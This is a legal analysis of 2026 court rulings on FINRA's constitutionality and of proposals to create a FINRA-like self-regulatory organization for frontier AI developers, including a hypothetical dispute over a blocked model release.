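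In *Smith v. SEC* (Readler, Murphy and Bloomekatz, 2026), decided on 27 March, the Sixth Circuit upheld FINRA's sanctions against Eric Smith, who ran a Michigan company that owned a broker but had never registered with FINRA himself. FINRA had found that he sold bonds using misleading documents. It barred him and ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution, and the SEC affirmed. The court held that FINRA had authority over Smith because the statute covers "persons associated with" a member firm, including anyone who controls one. It did not decide his claim to a jury under *Jarkesy*, the 2024 ruling on SEC fraud penalties, because he had not raised it before the SEC, and the securities statute generally bars courts from considering objections that the SEC never heard.

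Judge Chad Readler nevertheless wrote, for himself and Judge Eric Murphy, that Smith "may well have been entitled to a jury trial" had he raised the claim in time. The Sixth Circuit's *Smith v. SEC*, in its amended version of June 2026, keeps this passage. Readler compared the case with *Jarkesy* point by point:

- The SEC had enforced one of the same antifraud provisions against both men, and it closely resembles the old common-law claim of fraud.
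- The restitution looked like ordinary money damages, because FINRA had not traced the investors' money to any particular fund, and Smith had to pay FINRA if he could not find a victim.
- The long history of brokers disciplining one another rests on their consent, and Smith had tried to stay out of FINRA.

The last of these points applies only to people like Smith. Most brokers register, and in doing so they agree to FINRA's procedures. Murphy wrote separately about these brokers, comparing membership in an early stock exchange to an arbitration agreement, in which each side chooses to give up a judge and jury. But brokers must now join FINRA to do business, and Murphy asked whether Congress can make them give up a jury as a condition of entering the market, as AltsWire's *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers* explains. Judge Rachel Bloomekatz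 agreed with the result but objected to discussing a claim the court could not reach. She has a point, since the discussion is not binding, but two appellate judges have now set out how the claim might succeed.

Readler's analysis depends on a concession that FINRA made to defend itself. Smith initially raised private nondelegation and Appointments Clause claims as well, but withdrew them after accepting FINRA's reply that it acts only as a subordinate "aid" to the SEC. If FINRA only aids the SEC, then the SEC imposes the sanction, and *Jarkesy* limits what the SEC may impose without a jury.

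FINRA takes a different position in its own hearings. In FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent’s Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026), issued in May, a hearing officer refused a broker's demand for a jury because FINRA is private. He wrote that the SEC "has no role to play" in a FINRA disciplinary proceeding unless someone later asks it for review. He also held that the broker had waived any jury right by registering. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because one describes the case before the SEC takes it up and the other describes it afterwards, but they are in tension. A FINRA sanction that more closely resembles a recommendation to the SEC is safer from a nondelegation challenge but more exposed to a jury-trial claim under *Jarkesy*.

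On 10 June 2026, Smith's lawyers asked the Sixth Circuit to rehear the case. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban and several legal advocacy groups filed briefs in support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026).

### Howell dismisses Alpine's suit

On 23 April 2026 Judge Howell dismissed Alpine's suit. Unlike in 2023, she ruled on the claims themselves, deciding seven of the eight counts for FINRA. She held that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth.

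Howell applied the government entity test from *Lebron* and wrote that "the question is not close", because the government neither created FINRA nor chooses its leaders. The Appointments Clause and removal claims therefore both failed. A federal court in Texas had rejected an Appointments Clause claim against FINRA on the same ground in February. Howell rejected the due process claim because a private decision does not become the government's act merely because the government may later adopt it.

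On private nondelegation, she wrote that "[a]t every turn, FINRA is subordinate to the SEC". She relied on the SEC's power to rewrite any FINRA rule and review any FINRA decision, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. She also wrote that the SEC, not FINRA, excludes people from the securities market, and may do so "upon FINRA's recommendation".

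This description fits rules and fines better than it fits bars. FINRA's bar on Frank Black was more than a recommendation in practice, since it kept him out for years before the SEC ruled. That delay is a more serious problem than the one Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in other challenges, raised with Financial Planning. He argued that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from an incomplete record that FINRA has compiled. That seems too strong, given that the SEC threw out Black's bar partly because of how FINRA had handled the evidence.

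Howell found no jurisdiction over one count, the jury claim, and held that Alpine must take it directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). She remarked that the Constitution does not require private membership organizations to hold jury trials before fining their members, but she did not need to decide that. A month earlier, the judge in *Black* had treated the jury claim as structural and taken the opposite view on jurisdiction, so the district courts disagree even about where a broker should bring this claim.

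On 21 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in a case involving the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules, on which Howell had relied. A seller of annuities and life insurance had asked the SEC in 2021 to repeal or amend three FINRA arbitration rules, and the SEC had refused. The court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal and told it to reconsider, as Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) reports. The ruling was not about the Constitution, but it probably strengthens FINRA's constitutional defense, because it is harder to call the SEC a rubber stamp if it must give reasons for leaving a FINRA rule unchanged.

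### *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons the statute required. The Supreme Court had upheld that statute in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that precedent and held that the President may remove such commissioners at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, also decided in 2026, it treated the Federal Reserve differently because of the country's long tradition of protecting central banking from politics.

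Neither case was about FINRA, so their effect on it has to be inferred. The securities statutes do not expressly protect SEC commissioners from removal, and the protection assumed in *Free Enterprise Fund* depended on *Humphrey's Executor*. With that precedent gone, the President can almost certainly dismiss a commissioner over a policy disagreement, including one about the commissioner's handling of FINRA. This helps FINRA as long as it counts as private, because its defense is that an accountable government agency has the final say, and the SEC is now more accountable.

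It does not resolve Walker and the Fifth Circuit's objection, however, because a President who can dismiss the whole SEC still has no direct way to stop a particular FINRA investigation. *Slaughter* may even strengthen that objection, because if the President must be able to remove the people who execute federal law, a critic will ask why he cannot remove those who work for FINRA.

The effect would be much worse for an SRO that a court found to be part of the government. Its leaders would be officers executing federal law, and the SEC can now remove FINRA's directors only on limited grounds. If those directors counted as principal officers, *Slaughter* would very probably end their protection from removal. The answer is less certain if they counted as inferior officers. Because *Slaughter* removed the layer of protection around the SEC, a court could say that only a single layer remains,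 as *Free Enterprise Fund* allowed. But after *Slaughter*, a court would be unlikely to extend that allowance to people who write rules and prosecute, so the protection would probably end in either case. The appointment problem would still remain.

After *Slaughter*, more depends on whether FINRA is private, and challengers have a new argument that it is not.

### The cases still open

That argument appears in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, now before the D.C. Circuit. In December 2025, the SEC upheld FINRA's discipline of William Kielczewski, a broker, and rejected his constitutional claims. He asked the court to review the decision in January 2026. Because he is appealing a final order, the court can decide his claims without first considering whether he faces irreparable harm, as it had in *Alpine*. The court had not scheduled oral argument by 22 July, when a conservative legal group filed a brief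 supporting him.

Andrews and Morgan (2026), in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*, argue that FINRA is in effect a government agency. The SEC can change any FINRA rule, and Congress requires FINRA to enforce federal law. If this arrangement is constitutional, they argue, Congress could undo *Slaughter* by replacing independent agencies with nonprofit corporations. They imagine a "Federal Trade Corporation" that licenses every business in interstate commerce and can cancel the license of any firm that disobeys.

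The example is effective, but it proves less than they suggest. Such a corporation would still need a government agency with the final say over its rules and sanctions, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss that agency's leaders. The brief also quotes *Lebron*'s statement that Congress cannot escape the Constitution by using the corporate form, but it doesn't apply the test from that decision. FINRA mostly fails that test, and an appeals court cannot replace it. Kielczewski may have a better chance with Walker's theory that anyone who exercises this kind of power is an officer, whoever employs them.

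After Howell's ruling, Alpine's lawyer, Maranda Fritz, said the firm would appeal, which would take the case to the same court. Separately from the lawsuit, Alpine appealed to the SEC in April 2025 against its ordinary expulsion.

Black's petitions are proceeding again in the Fourth Circuit, but he may face the obstacle that stopped Smith. The SEC ruled in January 2026 that he had raised his constitutional objections too late. If the Fourth Circuit agrees, it could decide the case without ruling on them.

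FINRA may be most vulnerable in the Fifth Circuit, the only circuit that has struck down a private regulator's enforcement powers, which it has done twice. In December 2025, Robbi Jones and the brokerage firm Kipling Jones petitioned that court to review an SEC order against them. The SEC had considered and rejected their nondelegation and Appointments Clause claims, so they should avoid Smith's difficulty.

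## Proposals of 2026 for a FINRA-like regulator of AI, tested against the cases

While judges were considering these challenges, people in industry and government proposed a similar self-regulator for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The idea gained support in the summer of 2026, after the government began intervening in model releases without a settled procedure. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two new models, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the measures excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story.

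### The proposals

In April, Harvard law student Mark Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition discourages caution, because a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut corners unless the same rules bind them all. Thomas wanted Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum, an association to which most leading developers already belong, into an SRO that could suspend models released in breach of its rules, fine their developers or, in extreme cases, put them out of business.

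Google's June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to this body that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check the developer's procedures once a year. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), so the body would have little power at first. Google also lists the accounting board from *Free Enterprise Fund* among the private bodies it would imitate, but that board is a poor model for a private regulator because everyone in the case accepted that it was part of the government.

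On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

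Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator similar to FINRA that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but the President had not yet seen it. Claims Journal calls the proposed body an "independent regulatory agency", so it is unclear whether it would be private.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published on 30 July, Thomas (2026) dropped the idea of a new agency and proposed building the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. He also gave the supervisor, not the SRO, the main responsibility for the heaviest penalties.

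| Proposal | Must developers join? | Who supervises? | Who picks the board? | Who can block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Yes, by statute | A new agency | Each firm has a seat; independent directors need the agency's approval | The SRO, with the agency having the final say |
| Google, June | Yes, if they have built a frontier model | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Not specified | Not specified |
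| Hassabis, July | No at first; later they must pass its tests | The federal government, with no agency named | Not specified | Nobody at first; later the standards body |
| Bessent plan, July | Not reported | The SEC | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas, July | Yes, by statute | An enlarged CAISI | Firms elect the industry directors; industry and independent directors must both approve new independent ones; the agency has a veto | The SRO before release; mainly the agency afterwards |

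Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His approach avoids the private nondelegation doctrine, because a government body would make the decision.

### What the White House and Congress have done

The White House has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

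Officials then circulated a draft order calling for an AI SRO, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) had also reported the delay by 28 August in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord instead. Each company promised to maintain internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of its own board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Under the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences"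 for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that enforcement was an open question.

The accord does not create an AI SRO. No statute compels a company to sign or obey it, so it resembles the early brokers' agreements more than FINRA, and the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of them, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act of 23 July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) does not list SRO membership among the bill's requirements. It is unclear whether any of the other bills would create an AI SRO. The United States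 did not have one as of mid-October, and there is no clear sign that this had changed by early December.

### Three views of what the Constitution allows

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, who co-wrote its brief in *Kielczewski*, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that a FINRA for AI would be unlawful because FINRA itself breaches the Appointments Clause. He says FINRA's staff examine firms, write rules and enforce federal law without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers.

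Morgan assumes that FINRA's staff are subject to the clause although they work for a private corporation. Judge Howell and a federal court in Texas both rejected this in 2026, and Morgan does not discuss the government entity test on which they relied. Judge Walker's opinion in *Alpine* gives him some support, and the D.C. Circuit could still adopt it in *Kielczewski*. Even if it does, Morgan's conclusion about AI would be too broad. Someone who tests a model and publishes the results has very little of the "significant authority" that makes a person an officer. Congress could also have the head of the supervising agency appoint anyone who hears disciplinary cases. Morgan's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a close copy of FINRA than to the first stage of Hassabis's plan.

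The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks Congress could use private bodies if it divided their functions. It predicts that the government would control an AI SRO ever more closely, as it did the securities SROs. Close supervision would cause the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid, but without it the SRO would hold public power without accountability. Cato therefore proposes several private evaluators, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its field. An evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing them.

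This division would fit specialized models better than general ones. A frontier model can have both cyber and biological abilities, so it would need several clearances and might have to wait for the slowest evaluator. Competition among evaluators would also reward lenient ones, a danger Cato acknowledges. Cato also recommends, however many evaluators there are, that a federal agency either make any decision that compels disclosure, imposes sanctions or stops a release, or promptly review it before it takes effect. *Alpine* required advance review only for expulsions, so Cato's proposal would protect developers considerably more than that ruling protects brokers.

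Thomas's July design is closer to FINRA. The agency would approve every new rule, hear appeals from the SRO's decisions and be able to enforce the rules itself. After an appeal to the agency, a developer could go to federal court. This design would probably satisfy the Sixth Circuit but perhaps not the Fifth, which also objects to what a private body does before the agency gets involved.

Thomas also presents the SRO as a way to recover some of the independence that agencies lost in *Slaughter*, because the President could not remove its directors. That independence would be an advantage under a President who favors or punishes particular companies. But Morgan and Judge Walker object to this same independence, and a court may be less willing to treat the body as private if its supporters recommend it as a way around presidential control.

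### Membership and rules

A voluntary AI SRO is the safest option legally. If a developer can leave and still release its models, the SRO exercises no more government power than an ordinary trade association. Thomas suggests starting this way, with federal agencies buying AI only from companies that follow standards the SRO has written and CAISI has approved. A company that sells mostly to the government would have little choice but to follow them, but the government would be deciding what to buy. The practical weakness is that a company under competitive pressure can leave when the rules become a burden.

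Compulsory membership solves that problem but brings in the private nondelegation doctrine. The *Alpine* majority accepted that brokers must join FINRA, so compulsion is not unlawful in itself, but it matters who decides which companies must join. Hassabis would let the standards body set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and Google would let either its proposed body or a federal institute do so. If existing members helped make that decision, they could subject a rival to their rules or exclude it from writing them, which is close to the conflict of interest in *Carter Coal*. Thomas gives the decision to the agency, which seems clearly better.

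Agency approval of rules has the firmest support in the cases, because *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research* both upheld private bodies whose work needed an agency's approval. For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as a rule. In April, Thomas proposed that updates to benchmarks and test methods take effect at once, as some of FINRA's changes do, and that the agency be able to suspend them later. But raising the pass mark on a test can block a model just as a new rule can. Requiring agency approval within a short deadline would be safer, and it need not slow the work much, because Hassabis expects to revise the tests about every quarter.

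### Who chooses the board

Thomas's proposed board shows how hard it is for an SRO to be both private and subordinate to an agency. In his July article, he lists confirming the board among the agency's functions, but later says that the agency could veto candidates and "need not affirmatively confirm them". The difference could matter under the *Lebron* test. An AI SRO created by statute to prevent catastrophes would probably meet the first two conditions, so its private status would depend on the third, whether the government has permanent authority to appoint most of the directors. A veto is not an appointment, but requiring the agency to confirm directors before they join the board comes closer to one, and *Lebron* does not settle whether it is close enough.

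If a court did find the board governmental, the protection from removal that Thomas proposes for its members would weaken the board's constitutional defense. Only the board could remove them, so the President would have even less control than he had over the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund*. Striking down that protection would not fix the problem with how members are appointed. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors, but if they were officers, Congress would be appointing them itself, which *Buckley* forbids.

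Reducing the agency's role creates the opposite risk. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's appointment of the private company's directors helped show that the company was subordinate. Under Thomas's proposal, the agency would appoint nobody and could edit the SRO's rules only on certain subjects. Such an AI SRO would be more independent than FINRA, and so more exposed to a nondelegation claim.

The agency can avoid much of this conflict if it has full power to change the corporation's rules and reverse its sanctions but no power to appoint its directors. Developers could found the corporation privately, as the brokers' regulators founded FINRA, and choose its board under general requirements for independent directors. However, a partisan agency could then weaken or distort the safety rules, and Thomas limited the agency's powers for this reason.

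### Investigations and penalties

An AI SRO would need to see training data, unreleased models and internal test results. A developer that refused could lose access to the market, so the demand would carry the force of law even before any penalty. FINRA can defend its own demands for information by pointing out that brokers have investigated one another since the eighteenth century. AI developers have only a few years of voluntary frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum, so an AI SRO would have to defend its demands almost entirely on the ground that the government supervises it.

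It would be easier to oversee than FINRA. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, far fewer than FINRA has. An agency could realistically follow every serious investigation of a dozen companies, and Congress could let the agency stop or take over any of them. This would meet part of Judge Walker's objection without requiring government officials to do all the technical work.

Thomas lets the SRO order extra tests or closer monitoring as penalties and expects the agency to handle large fines and the suspension of released models. This is safer than his April version, which let the SRO impose both. A fined developer might still claim a right to a jury trial under *Jarkesy*. The claim would probably be weak if the developer had skipped a required test, because that has no obvious counterpart in the old common law. It would be stronger if the developer had lied to the SRO about the results, which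 looks much more like fraud.

### When the SRO refuses to clear a model

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield has finished a model and plans to release it in two weeks. The AI SRO finds that the model can help an unskilled person break into hospital networks, and refuses to clear it. Larkfield replies that the testers had switched off a safeguard that every customer would have. The legal position depends on the refusal's effect.

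Suppose first that the SRO only publishes a test report. Nothing then stops Larkfield from releasing the model, even recklessly, though hospitals may not buy it and insurers may ask questions. Larkfield has hardly any nondelegation claim, because nobody has used government power against it.

Now suppose that federal law forbids the release of any model the SRO has not cleared. Larkfield appeals to the agency, which rules five months later that the company was right about the safeguard. By then, rivals have released better models. The agency formally had the final say, but a private body decided whether the model reached the market while it was still valuable. This is close to the reasoning in *Alpine*.

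Larkfield is still better off than Alpine, which would have had to close. Larkfield can keep selling its older models, so it will probably survive until the agency decides. A court might compare the delay with a fine that the agency can later cancel, although the agency cannot give back five months of sales. The comparison would fail for a start-up with a single model and little cash, which might close just as Alpine would have. A statute that makes the rule bind at once would therefore be awkward, because the rule could be lawful against a large developer and unlawful against a small one.

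In a third version, the SRO sends its findings and a recommendation to the agency, which has 20 days to examine the evidence and order Larkfield not to release the model. Without an order, Larkfield may release it. This version comes closest to *Adkins*, and it largely answers Morgan if a properly appointed official signs the order. Even Judge Walker's objection is much weaker here, because the private body has tested a product without punishing anyone.

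Larkfield must still wait 20 days. If the SRO's recommendation triggers the wait, a private body has delayed the release by its own decision. Congress could avoid this by imposing the same waiting period on every frontier model. Hassabis's 30 days would leave ten for the SRO's tests and twenty for the agency, though ten days is rather short for thorough testing.

The deadline creates another difficulty, because if the agency misses it, the model is released however dangerous the SRO thinks it is. Congress could reverse the rule so that a missed deadline blocks the release. *Consumers' Research* offers some support for treating an agency's failure to act as approval of a private body's work, but that case concerned a fee estimate. A ban that took effect because no official had looked at it would have much the same problem as Alpine's expulsion. Having the agency sign every recommendation unread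 would be little better, so the third version works only if the agency has enough experts of its own.

Withdrawing a model already in use is harder. In *Alpine*, the court said that an automatic stay until the SEC ruled would solve the problem. When a broker is accused of overcharging customers, the harm from waiting is mostly financial. But if the SRO discovered the hospital problem after release, an automatic stay would leave the model available to attackers until the review ended. If Larkfield had published the model for anyone to download, a later order could not recall the copies.

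The Cato Institute suggests that the statute should specify in advance whether a model may stay in use during an appeal under interim safeguards. Larkfield might, for instance, restrict the model to customers it has vetted. If the danger were urgent, the agency could order the suspension itself and review it within days. *Alpine* limits what a private body may do before the government acts, so it would not prevent such an order. The export controls of June 2026 show that the government can act quickly against a model, though Anthropic's complaint about them shows why a developer would want a prompt hearing afterwards.
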